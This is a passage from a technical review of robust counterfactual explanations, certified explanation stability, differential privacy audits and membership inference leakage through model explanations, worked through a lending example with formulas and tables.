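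Stable Neighbor Search starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the model is confident and its output changes slowly. In a neural network, moving further from the original application can bring the applicant closer to another part of the boundary, so distance alone is not enough. Distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates. Black and colleagues motivate the search with a theorem about retraining the network's last layer, but it doesn't bound the number of failures, so the zeros in the table are test results without a guarantee. *RecourseBench* (2026), a project that repeats published recourse experiments, matched the zero for German credit but came within 15% of only 17 of the 36 figures it checked. Some misses arose because the original figure was zero, which makes a relative error meaningless.

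### Counterfactuals that allow for every deletion

Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right...*, build the deletions into the search for a counterfactual. For an applicant x₀, their method, ROCERF, looks for the solution to this problem:

minimize ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f_W(x) ≥ 0 for every set W of k records

f_W is the model retrained without the records in W, and it approves an application when its score is at least zero. With 100,000 loans and ten deletions, the problem involves about 3 × 10⁴³ models. ROCERF therefore estimates each retrained score with influence functions:

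f_W(x) ≈ f(x) + (1/n) · Σ_{i in W} aᵢ(x), where aᵢ(x) = β(x)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here β(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the model's parameters, gᵢ is the gradient of record i's loss, and H is the matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss. The estimated effects of the deletions simply add up, so the worst set consists of the k records with the lowest aᵢ(x). One condition replaces all the others:

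f(x) + (1/n) · (sum of the k lowest aᵢ(x)) ≥ m

The margin m allows for the error in the estimate.

For regularized logistic regression, Krishna and colleagues prove that, if a solution exists, a suitable m makes the counterfactual valid after any k deletions. The applicant has to move at most kC/(n‖θ‖) further than for an ordinary counterfactual, where θ is the vector of weights and C doesn't depend on n. They show that the error in the estimate and the estimated change in the score are both at most proportional to k/n, so moving the application far enough in the direction of θ makes up for both.

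Krishna and colleagues extend the proof to non-linear models under stronger conditions. For example, H must have an inverse of bounded size at every setting of the parameters. The counterfactual then lies farther from the original input by the distance needed to raise the score by kC/n. They acknowledge that complex models such as neural networks may not meet these conditions.

The ROCERF experiments don't test the guarantee, because they set m to zero and deleted 0.5% to 5% of the records at random instead of choosing the worst ones. With logistic regression, nearly all the counterfactuals survived, but they were further from the original input than ordinary counterfactuals, by 65% on a German credit dataset, 12% on data about criminal defendants and 10% on census data. For neural networks, ROCERF used a local linear approximation from LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. Those counterfactuals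 were 2.3 to 4.1 times as far away as ordinary ones, and some still failed.

### A margin for two features

A lender with a linear model can calculate a safe margin without estimating the effect of any loan. Krishna and colleagues bound the movement of the weights as one step in their proof, and the logistic regression from the loan example gives a bound of the same form. Suppose the lender deletes k loans and retrains on the rest. The earlier argument for one replaced loan applies again, but the gradient of the old objective at the new weights w′ now has length at most 2k/n. The deleted loans contribute up to k/n, and averaging over fewer loans contributes up to another k/n. Therefore,

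‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2k/(λn) = 2k/(0.01 × 100,000) = 0.002k

Suppose the only features are income and debt, both in units of €200,000. The weights are (3, −4), and the lender approves an application if its score is at least zero. An applicant with an income of €60,000 and a debt of €120,000 has the input (0.3, 0.6) and a score of 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5. The weight vector has length 5, so the boundary is 1.5/5 = 0.3 away. The closest counterfactual is (0.48, 0.36), which is an income of €96,000 and a debt of €72,000.

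Every input has length at most 1, so k deletions can lower a score by at most 0.002k. A counterfactual that scores at least 0.002k on the current model is therefore certain to survive them. To reach that score, the applicant has to move 0.002k/5 = 0.0004k past the current boundary. This is also the furthest the boundary can move within the range of possible applications.

| Deletions to survive | Margin in the score | Distance to move | Advised income | Advised debt |
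|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | €96,000 | €72,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.304 | €96,480 | €71,360 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.340 | €100,800 | €65,600 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.700 | €144,000 | €8,000 |

Protection against ten deletions requires very little extra change from the applicant. Beyond 2,500 deletions, no application can have the required margin, because no score can exceed 5. With only 1,000 loans in the training data, the limit would be 25 deletions.

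The calculation is conservative because it assumes that every deleted loan has the largest possible effect and that all of them shift the weights in the same direction. ROCERF uses the actual loans and would usually require a smaller change from the applicant, but the lender would need a value for C to certify the result.

The same bound also applies when loans are added, but a routine update adds too many for the bound to be practical. Adding 10,000 loans would require a margin of about 18. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, whatever the new model predicts.

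For models without such a bound, the lender can use the disjoint blocks described earlier. Suppose it averages the approval probabilities of 100 models, each trained on its own block, and approves at 0.5. Deleting one loan moves the average by at most 0.01 if the lender retrains with the same seeds, so a counterfactual with an average of 0.6 survives any ten deletions. This holds even for neural networks.

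### Newer guarantees against retraining

Most recent methods protect against a specified set of future models, so a deletion guarantee also requires a proof that the retrained model belongs to that set.

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, let the weights move by up to a fixed distance r and look for the recourse that best balances validity against how much the applicant must change, under the worst change in the weights. For logistic regression and similar models, they reduce the search to two convex problems per feature. They claim a proof for every L^p distance with finite p, but the proof assumes that the worst change affects only one weight. This holds when r limits the sum of the absolute changes, but not when it limits their Euclidean length. With r = 0.2 and the application (0.6, 0.8), changing one weight lowers the score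 by at most 0.16, while changing both can lower it by 0.2. In this two-feature example, the lender could use the method safely by multiplying the Euclidean bound by √2. For neural networks, Kyaw and colleagues offer only tests.

*ElliCE* (2026) looks for counterfactuals that stay valid under every model almost as accurate as the current one. These models form the Rashomon set, which it approximates with an ellipsoid. The approach suits deletion well. In the loan example, retraining after deleting any 100 loans gives weights that raise the original objective by at most 0.0002, so the exact Rashomon set with that tolerance contains every possible retrained model. The lender would still have to show that the ellipsoid contains them too.

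Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, use models that keep a probability distribution over their parameters. If the original model gives the counterfactual a probability of at least p of the desired outcome, they prove that the updated model gives it at least

p − 2√(KL/2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution has changed. In one test, they added 1% of the data. The estimated KL was 0.00033, which guaranteed a probability of 0.972, and the actual probability was 0.998. But the lender learns KL only after the update, when it could simply check the counterfactual on the new model. To make a promise in advance, it would need a separate bound on KL for any deletion.

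Another approach is to test the counterfactual on many plausible models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generator to suggest applications to which an ensemble gives a high average probability of approval. Agreement within the ensemble is useful evidence that a counterfactual will survive ordinary retraining, but it can't rule out a rare deletion that would invalidate the counterfactual.

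Tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba show that a counterfactual certified against one kind of change may not survive another. The method APΔS certifies counterfactuals against small random changes to a network's parameters. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining with a new seed. Retraining from new seeds on resampled data moved the parameters by up to 0.7, compared with the 0.008 the certificate allowed for. When Kostrzewa and Zięba raised the allowance to match, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the 15 requests they tried on that dataset.

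RobX, which moves counterfactuals towards training points with favourable outcomes, had a survival rate of at least 99.4% for every dataset and kind of change. But it has no certificate, and on home equity data its counterfactuals were 2.6 to 3.8 times as far away as those of APΔS.

### Private recourse

If a counterfactual is computed only from a differentially private model and the application, it has the same differential privacy guarantee as the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues conjecture that private training would also make recourse more reliable. This is true only if the counterfactual clears the decision boundary by a margin, because otherwise a fresh draw of the privacy noise can invalidate it even when no records are deleted.

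In the two-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.019 per weight would cause about half of all counterfactuals on the boundary to fail when the lender retrains. A margin of about 0.064 would reduce this to roughly 1%. If new private models trained on the current data would reject a counterfactual 1% of the time, differential privacy with ε = 0.5 guarantees that deleting one loan raises this to at most 1.65%. For ten deletions, group privacy multiplies the 1% by 148, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The margin calculation works better here, since 100 deletions add only 0.2 to the required margin.

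*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) avoids this growth by comparing the current model, for each request, with one that never used the data in that request but went through the same earlier deletions. Differential privacy then protects each independent request about equally well, with a penalty that depends on the largest single request. This helps people who request deletion, but an applicant following the lender's advice still needs that advice to remain valid after all the deletions together.

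If the model isn't private, the lender can make the choice of counterfactual private instead. Yao and Zhao (2026), in *Where Privacy Belongs*, do this for models that classify the nodes of a network, such as people linked by friendships. Their method gives each possible change on a fixed public list a score u between 0 and 1, with high scores for small changes that reverse the prediction. It then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(εu/2). They prove that the complete answer is ε-differentially private for the links in the network, with δ = 0. The proof assumes a fixed model, so it doesn't cover the training records.

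The proof would extend to training records if the list of changes didn't depend on them, because the scores stay between 0 and 1 whatever the model. But the advice would often be wrong. Suppose the lender lists 1,000 possible changes, scoring the 100 that would lead to approval 1 and the others 0. At ε = 0.5, the applicant would receive advice that works only 12% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. At ε = 8, it would work 86% of the time, but the privacy guarantee would be very weak, and each further applicant would add 8 to the total ε.

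## Checking a claimed guarantee

A certificate can be wrong because its proof contains a mistake or because the software doesn't do what the proof describes. Someone who can run the software may be able to expose either error with a membership inference attack, because differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work. Reading the certificate closely takes no computing and catches many common errors.

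### How an attack gives a lower bound on ε

*Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) sets out the usual procedure. For the lender's explanations, it would work as follows:

1. Take the 100,000 loans as one dataset, and add one unusual loan, called a canary, to make its neighbour.
2. Run the whole pipeline many times on each dataset with fresh randomness, and explain the same application each time.
3. Reduce each explanation to a score, such as the length of the attribution vector, and guess that the canary was in the data whenever the score passes a threshold.
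4. Count how often the guess is "in" with the canary (the true-positive rate t) and without it (the false-positive rate f).

The limit on membership inference given earlier, t ≤ e^ε · f + δ, rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f)

If t is 5% and f is 0.1%, then ε is at least 3.9, and a certificate that claims 0.5 is false.

This attack is right only 52% of the time when half the runs include the canary. An attack with t = 60% and f = 40% is right more often, 60% of the time, but shows only that ε is at least 0.4. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of leakage. Researchers now prefer to report t at a very low f, such as 0.1%, to show whether an attacker can identify a few people with near certainty.

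Some attacks are better at recognizing that a record is absent. For these, *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives a second bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − f − δ)/(1 − t)). With t = 99.9% and f = 95%, the first formula gives 0.05 and the second gives 3.9.

### Allowing for chance

If an attack flags the canary in one run and never raises a false alarm, f is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε, even if the attack's one detection was a lucky guess. Auditors avoid this by replacing t with a lower confidence limit and f with an upper one, usually from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact for counts of independent runs. The table shows the effect when the observed rates stay at 5% and 0.1%.

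| Runs on each dataset | Flagged with the canary | Flagged without it | ε is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 3.7 |

The number of runs also limits what an audit can prove. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, even an attack that makes no errors can't show that ε is above 5.6.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this method to refute a published guarantee that a variant of DP-SGD for recognizing handwritten digits had an ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on the ordinary data and 100,000 with one mislabelled digit added. The error on that digit fell below their threshold for 4,922 of the models trained on it and 174 of the others. The raw rates give an ε of 3.3. After allowing for sampling error, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a chance of being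 wrong below one in ten billion.

They picked the digit and the threshold in preliminary runs, then discarded those models and trained new ones. Many auditors instead try every threshold on the same scores and report the highest resulting bound, which favours thresholds that did well by luck. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* by simulating audits of a mechanism whose true privacy loss they knew. Up to 19.4% of the supposed 95% bounds exceeded the true value, so about one time in five, such an auditor could wrongly conclude that a correct system violates its guarantee.

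When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated the bounds from earlier audits with valid methods, the bounds fell by between 5% and 93%. In one audit of models with a stated ε of 1, the average bound dropped from 0.54 to 0.04. They suggest a form of cross-validation as a reasonable default. It divides the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part in turn, computes a bound from the other four parts, and reports the highest of the five bounds after correcting for the five attempts.

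Training thousands of models is impractical for a large neural network. Another kind of audit trains only one model on data that may contain thousands of canaries, with a coin flip deciding whether each is included, and counts how many flips an attacker guesses correctly. The guesses all depend on the same model, so they aren't independent, and the audit needs a special bound instead of ordinary confidence intervals. With 5,000 canaries and a stated ε of 8, the audit gave a valid lower bound on ε of about 3.1 on average. A single run can therefore refute a false privacy claim, but it is nearly useless for establishing stability.

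### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A differential privacy guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attack, but an audit tries only one attack on a few pairs. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) therefore treats an audit that finds no violation as inconclusive. A better attack, a more unusual canary or more runs might have found one.

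The audits that Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated show that the ε an auditor can prove depends heavily on the attack. In two audits of image classifiers with a stated ε of 8, an auditor who saw only the finished models could prove an ε of about 1.1, while one who could watch every training step proved 5.4, though the models and datasets also differed. The lower figure reflects the attack more than the model's privacy.

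Simple attacks can also discard the relevant information. *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (2024) points out that a threshold attack amounts to comparing two histograms with only two bins each. Reducing an explanation to a single score loses even more. If including one loan in the training data reversed the sign of every attribution, the attribution vector's length would stay the same, and an attack based on length would miss the change.

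The test of DP-FedSHAP, which adds noise to the SHAP values of a shared fraud detector, has this kind of weakness. Gul and Homayounvala acknowledge that their attacker doesn't adapt to the noise and that their results come from a single draw of that noise.

### Checking the code directly

An attack can show that a guarantee is false, but not where the mistake is. In the digit example, Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to find it. The program clipped gradients that were already divided by the batch size of 4,096, but it also divided the sensitivity by 4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too small.

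Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, automate much of this search. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records every value that enters a noise-adding function, along with the noisy result. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, replacing each new noisy result with the recorded one. Only the inputs to the noise-adding functions should then differ, and by no more than the declared sensitivity. In one example, a program doubles a count of records but declares a sensitivity of 1. Datasets of three and four records give inputs of 6 and 8, which differ by 2 and so exceed the declared sensitivity.

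The check needs only two runs, and it found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. Like an attack, it can miss errors that the chosen datasets don't trigger. A lender could run it with a canary record whose income is higher than any in the data, and see whether the scaling constants, the SHAP background or the clipping level change.

### What explanations leak

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) gave the first evidence that explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training makes a model more confident about the records it has seen, and when a model is confident, its output changes less in response to small changes in the input. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient of a predicted probability p is p(1 − p) times the weights. The gradient is about nine times as long at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.99, so a short gradient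 is some evidence that the record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues guessed membership from the variance of the attributions. According to Oksuz and colleagues, gradients leaked more membership information than methods that query the model on altered inputs, and the amount depended on overfitting, the number of features and the number of classes.

That attack worked on average but could hardly identify anyone with confidence. When Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, repeated it on image classifiers, its true-positive rate at f = 0.1% was only about 0.1% to 0.2%. They built a stronger attack for vision transformers, a type of neural network, that they had fine-tuned on five image datasets. The attacker fine-tunes many models with and without the target image, adds up the absolute attributions for each model, and fits a normal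 distribution to each group of totals. The attacker then checks which distribution better matches the total from the real model.

For saliency maps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel, this attack's true-positive rate at f = 0.1% was 9.3% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, 21% on pictures of food, and only 1.2% on traffic signs. A gradient-based version of SHAP leaked much less, with a rate of at most 0.6% on any dataset.

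Private fine-tuning at ε between 0.5 and 8 made the attack little better than guessing, though it still had slight success on CIFAR-10, mainly at ε = 8. At ε = 0.5 the guarantee explains this, since it limits the true-positive rate to about 0.17% when the false-positive rate is 0.1%. At ε = 8 it allows a true-positive rate of 100%, so this attack's poor performance there doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Huang and colleagues report that the models stayed accurate, but they didn't test whether the explanations were still useful.

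Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *DeepLeak*, attacking 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. Their attacker sees only the explanations. They then made each method leak less, either by adjusting its settings or by clipping the attributions, removing small ones and adding noise. The table gives true-positive rates for some of the methods at f = 0.1% on CIFAR-10.

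| Explanation method | Default settings | After their changes | After private training, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 0% | 13.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 0% | 0.3% |

Anchors searches for a few conditions that are enough to fix the prediction. It does this by querying the model on altered inputs, so methods of that type aren't always safer than gradients. ProtoDash returns representative examples from a dataset. If that dataset includes training records, private training alone can't protect them.

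These leakage figures are probably too high. The attacker learned from members resembling the target's training data and non-members from a different source, so the attack may partly detect differences between the two kinds of image. When both came from the same source, the true-positive rate ranged from 0.07% to 0.52% across the seven methods tested. Ben Hmida and colleagues also reported the best of 20 attempts with different seeds. On another dataset, private training raised the leakage figure for Anchors from 43% to 62%, which is hard to explain if the attack detects only membership.

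They report that their changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and that usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. But they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a method that returned the same picture for every input would get a perfect score. They also chose the settings that worked best against their own attack, and state that their defences carry no formal guarantee.

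Oksuz and colleagues conclude from their review that no kind of explanation is always unsafe. In one set of experiments, the attacker used the distance between a person and their counterfactual. At f = 1%, the attack had a true-positive rate of 5.1% for one recourse method on home equity loans, but it performed close to guessing in several tests on census and diabetes data. Outliers and records that are hard for the model to predict tend to leak more than others, so a low average can hide a few people who are easy to identify.

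Leakage also depends on what the attacker can obtain. An attacker who receives only predictions can train a substitute model and explain that model instead, so withholding explanations doesn't stop every attack. To find out what explanations add, researchers have to run the same attack with and without them. In *Explanations Leak* (2026), adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on brain-wave recordings from 58% to 77%. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues review, most of the attack's steps worked well without explanations, so explanations can't account for all of its success.

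### Leakage and dependence on one record

An attack and a stability test both measure how much one record changes the distribution of explanations. The attacker guesses "in" for a certain set of explanations, and t − f is how much the record changes the probability of that set. If one loan raises the chance that income comes first from 38% to 62%, an attacker who guesses "in" whenever income comes first has t = 62% and f = 38%. The largest possible t − f therefore equals the largest change the record can make to the expected value of any score between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5, this maximum cannot exceed 0.24.

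However, t − f measures how reliably an attacker can detect a change, not how large the change is. In the lender's logistic regression, one loan moves an attribution vector by at most 0.002, which no applicant would notice. Without noise, an attacker who knows all the other loans can still detect the change with certainty, so t − f is 1. Adding Gaussian noise of 0.019 to each weight lowers the attacker's best possible t − f to about 0.04, even though the loan's own effect on the weights stays the same.

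Attacks and stability tests also tend to look at different explanations. Most attackers request the explanation for the record whose membership they are testing, whereas an applicant wants to know how other people's loans affect their own explanation. The earlier method that searches the training data for a copy of the application exposes past borrowers without affecting new applicants. Conversely, a loan might change many applicants' explanations but not its own, and an attack that asks only about that loan would miss the effect.

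### A checklist for reading a certificate

Each item starts with a warning sign that a reader can look for in the certificate or the paper behind it.

1. There is no definition of neighbouring datasets, or the neighbours are two inputs or two explanations. The guarantee may then protect something other than a training record, such as a few pixels of a heatmap. The type of neighbour matters even for training records. Cebere and colleagues note that replacing a record can change a sum twice as much as removing one, so noise calibrated for removal may be only half of what a promise about replacement requires.

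2. The model stays fixed throughout the proof, or the noise gets smaller as the reference dataset grows. Such a proof probably covers only the reference data. The reader should ask what happens to the bound when the lender retrains the model without the record.

3. A scaling constant, sensitivity or clipping level is a "maximum observed value", a percentile or something "fitted to the data". One record can change that limit, and the noise doesn't hide the change unless the lender has spent part of the privacy budget on it. Gul and Homayounvala computed their clipping level from the SHAP vectors of members and non-members together. When they had used a separate level for each batch, their attack's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 52% between runs. An attack that is right 20% of the time is right 80% of the time once the attacker reverses its answers, so the clipping levels may themselves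 have revealed membership.

4. The value of ε applies "per query" or "per explanation", with no total. Gul and Homayounvala say they need no accounting across rounds, because each bank adds noise only once. But they tested 4,000 noisy vectors, and at their stated ε of 1.2 each, the basic composition rule gives a total of 4,800.

5. The noise comes from a fixed random seed. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same noise and subtract it, which leaves no privacy guarantee. A secret seed doesn't help if the program restarts from it for every explanation. Two attributions of 0.200 and 0.150 with the same noise of −0.900 become −0.700 and −0.750, and their difference is still exactly 0.050. The description of DP-FedSHAP specifies a fixed seed "for reproducibility". That is reasonable in an experiment, but a live system needs fresh, secret randomness.

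6. A bound for averaged models doesn't include the number of models. It probably assumes that the lender trains on every possible sample. In the lender's subbagging example, the guaranteed τ was more than ten times as large with 1,000 models as with unlimited ones.

7. The value of ε is above about 3. One record could then change the chance that income comes first by more than 90 percentage points. For attacks with false-positive rate f, the guarantee excludes nothing once ε reaches about ln(1/f), which is 4.6 for f = 1% and 6.9 for f = 0.1%. At ε = 8, an attacker who wrongly accuses one person in 1,000 could identify every borrower in the data without contradicting the certificate.

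## What a certified explanation tells its reader, and what it hides

An applicant who reads "income was the main reason" may take it as a fact about the model, about borrowers in general, or about what to change. A certificate guarantees a limit on how much any one past loan can affect that sentence. Under strict conditions, differential privacy also supports the claim that income matters for loans outside the lender's 100,000.

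### From the sample to the population

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that findings from a differentially private procedure carry over from a sample to the population behind it. Suppose the procedure returns a scoring rule that gives each loan a number between 0 and 1. Let a be the error the lender will accept and q the chance that the guarantee fails. If δ = 0 and

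ε ≤ a/2 and n ≥ 12 ln(4/q)/a²

then, except with probability q, the rule's average over the n loans is within a of its average over the population.

The lender can test whether income matters by having its private model predict each loan's outcome twice, once with the borrower's income and once with a fixed baseline in its place. A loan scores 1 if only the prediction with the income is correct, 0 if only the prediction with the baseline is correct, and ½ otherwise. An average score of 0.56 means that income adds 12 percentage points of accuracy. With a = 0.05, income adds between 2 and 22 points in the population.

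The theorem is useful because the lender chooses the rule after looking at the loans, and a rule chosen because it fits one sample may not fit any other. Dwork and colleagues give the example of entrants in data analysis competitions, who repeatedly tune their models against the same test set and then often do worse on fresh data. With a private procedure, the choice of rule can hardly depend on any one loan. Because post-processing preserves privacy, the same is true of everything an analyst decides after seeing only private results.

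Dwork and colleagues note that older notions of stability lack this property. The later decimals of a stable explanation can still reveal individual loans, and an analyst could use those decimals to pick a feature that matters only in this sample.

The theorem assumes that the loans are independent draws from the population, so it doesn't cover next year's applicants if the economy changes. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) extends it to any statistic that one record can change by at most 1/n, such as the error of the best small decision tree, and allows a much larger δ. The table shows what each version requires for a = 0.05 and q = 0.05, with the 2015 version in the last row.

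| Basis for the claim | Largest ε | δ | Loans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh loans and a rule chosen beforehand | not needed | not needed | 740 |
| Private procedure, original theorem with δ = 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 21,000 |
| Private procedure, original theorem with δ above 0 | 0.0125 | 10^−176 | 84,000 |
| Private procedure, later theorem | 0.0028 | 0.00014 | 568,000 |

The ε of 0.5 in the loan example is far too large for the theorem to be useful. Even with δ = 0, the theorem would allow an error of 1, the full range of a score between 0 and 1. A weaker guarantee still holds, that the sample and population averages differ by at most 0.24 on average over samples and seeds. With 100,000 loans and δ = 0.00001, the theorem of Bassily and colleagues can guarantee an error of at most 0.16 if ε is 0.0091. The lender's logistic regression would then need noise of about 1.1 on every weight, which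 would hide most of what it had learned.

A lender that wants to make one claim about income should therefore set aside 740 loans and test the claim on those. Differential privacy suits a dataset that many analysts will reuse, each choosing questions based on earlier answers.

### Stability as a minimum for science

Yu (2013), in *Stability*, argues that a scientific interpretation must be stable before anyone can rely on it. Her main example is an experiment in which people watched films in a brain scanner while researchers modelled the activity of each voxel, a cube of brain tissue about a millimetre wide. The researchers wanted to know which visual features drive a voxel's activity. The experimenter chooses whether to record for 1 hour 50 minutes or 2 hours 10 minutes, so the answer shouldn't depend on that choice.

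The researchers used the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that removes features from the model. Analysts usually set the strength of the penalty by how well the model predicts. Yu and a colleague also took stability into account. They divided the data into V blocks, refitted the model without each block in turn, and computed

instability = (1/V) · Σ_v ‖m_v − m̄‖² / ‖m̄‖²

where m_v holds the predictions of the model fitted without block v, and m̄ is the average of these predictions. Their rule picks a model with low instability that is never larger than the usual one.

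Across 2,088 voxels, the average number of features fell from 58.8 to 24.3, while the correlation between predicted and actual activity fell only from 0.506 to 0.499. More than half the features a neuroscientist might have reported as findings were therefore almost irrelevant to prediction. In simulations, the rule greatly reduced false discoveries but missed some true ones.

Yu defines stability relative to a purpose and a kind of change in the data. Leaving out a whole block of data is a much harsher test than leaving out one record, so a one-record certificate can't replace it. Gan and colleagues found that explanations are often less stable than the predictions they explain, so good predictions can't replace the block test either.

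A one-record certificate also limits how much a few bad records could have contributed to a finding. In the lender's logistic regression, replacing k loans moves any attribution vector by at most 0.002k. Ten planted loans can move it by at most 0.02, even for an application that contains a pattern the attacker chose. A hundred can move it by up to 0.2, which is enough to reorder many applicants' reasons.

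### Stable explanations that are empty or misleading

A lender could send every applicant the same attributions, for example 0.3 for income and −0.2 for debt ratio. This explanation is differentially private with ε = 0 and worst-case stable with τ = 0, but it doesn't depend on the model at all. A less obvious version mixes 10% of the real attribution vector with 90% of the constant one, which cuts τ tenfold without making the model any more stable.

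A certificate therefore needs to come with a measure of faithfulness. The usual test changes or deletes features and checks whether the prediction changes most when those features have large attributions. Fel and colleagues point out that the result depends on what replaces a deleted feature, so the test can favour explanation methods that use the same replacement. They also note that an explanation of a random model can score well, because faithfulness doesn't depend on how good the model is. The lender should run the test on invented applications, since computing a score from its loans would use that data again.

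Even a faithful, stable explanation can mislead someone who wants to know what to change. Suppose 20,000 of the past borrowers had prepaid phones, and 20% of them defaulted, compared with 10% of the others. Removing one loan changes either rate by at most about 0.005 percentage points, so the attribution to phone type can be very stable in a model that uses it. The association may also hold in the whole population. But if irregular income causes both the prepaid phone and the default, an applicant who switches to a phone contract will be no more likely to repay. Training on more loans would strengthen the certificate without solving this problem.

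### When the attributions must add up

Many attribution methods satisfy a sum rule, which makes faithfulness and stability conflict. For example, when SHAP uses one baseline, the changes in score as it adds features sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. This is true for every order of adding the features, so averaging over the orders preserves the total.

Suppose first that the baseline score is a fixed number b. Let f and f′ be the models trained with and without a certain loan, and let v_j and v′_j be the attributions of feature j for the same applicant x. Then

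Σ v_j = f(x) − b and Σ v′_j = f′(x) − b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

Σ (v_j − v′_j) = f(x) − f′(x) = Δ

The absolute changes in the attributions must therefore add up to at least |Δ|. With d features, the attribution vector must move by at least |Δ|/√d. If one loan changes an applicant's score by 0.5, the 20 attributions must change by at least 0.5 in total, and the vector must move by at least 0.11.

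The same inequality turns a certificate for explanations into one for predictions. If the attributions obey the sum rule and no single loan can move them by more than τ = 0.05, then no single loan can change any score by more than √20 × 0.05, or about 0.22. So a model whose predictions depend heavily on single loans can't have such a certificate.

The baseline is usually an application too, so its score can change when the model does. Δ is then the change in the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. A loan that shifts both scores equally leaves this difference unchanged, but a memorised loan changes it because it mostly affects applicants who resemble it.

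Differential privacy leads to the same conflict. The sum of private attributions is also private, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. If that sum exactly equals the applicant's score minus a fixed baseline, the score must be private too. Adding noise to the attributions of a non-private model avoids this requirement only by breaking the sum rule. With noise of 0.019 on each of 20 features, the total is typically off by about 0.085. The lender can't publish the difference as an "unexplained" item, because readers could then recover the exact score.

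A faithful explanation of a model that has memorised a record must depend on that record. To certify the explanation, the lender has to train a model that memorises less, and that model may be less accurate.

### Why a model may need to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a model has memorised the label yᵢ of record i by

Pr[f_D(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[f_{D∖i}(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

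which is how much the record's presence raises the chance that the model labels it correctly. His explanation for memorising starts from data made up of many small groups. A lender might have a single past loan to a beekeeper. From one example, the learning algorithm can't tell whether beekeepers are about one in 100,000 borrowers, in which case the example will help with future applicants, or so rare that it will never see another. If many groups have a frequency near 1/n, ignoring all the single examples adds up to a substantial error.

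Feldman proves that a model's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus a constant times the expected number of sole examples of a group that it gets wrong. He calculates the added error for 50,000 records and 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are the only example of their group. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and not fitting those records adds about 7 percentage points to the error.

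Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set.

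They also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, for which a single memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 0.15. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs, the training and test images looked alike. If attributions have to add up to the model's answer, a faithful explanation for any of these test images must depend noticeably on one training image.

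Private training limits memorisation directly. At ε = 0.5, including a record in the training data can raise the chance that the model labels it correctly by at most 0.24. If the rest of the data makes ten labels equally likely, a private model can label the record correctly at most 16.5% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

This limit adds more error for small groups. Feldman considers a population with two parts, each made up of 5,000 groups, with 50,000 records from one part and 10,000 from the other. Privacy with ε of about 1.8 adds at least about 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger part and 3.5 in the smaller.

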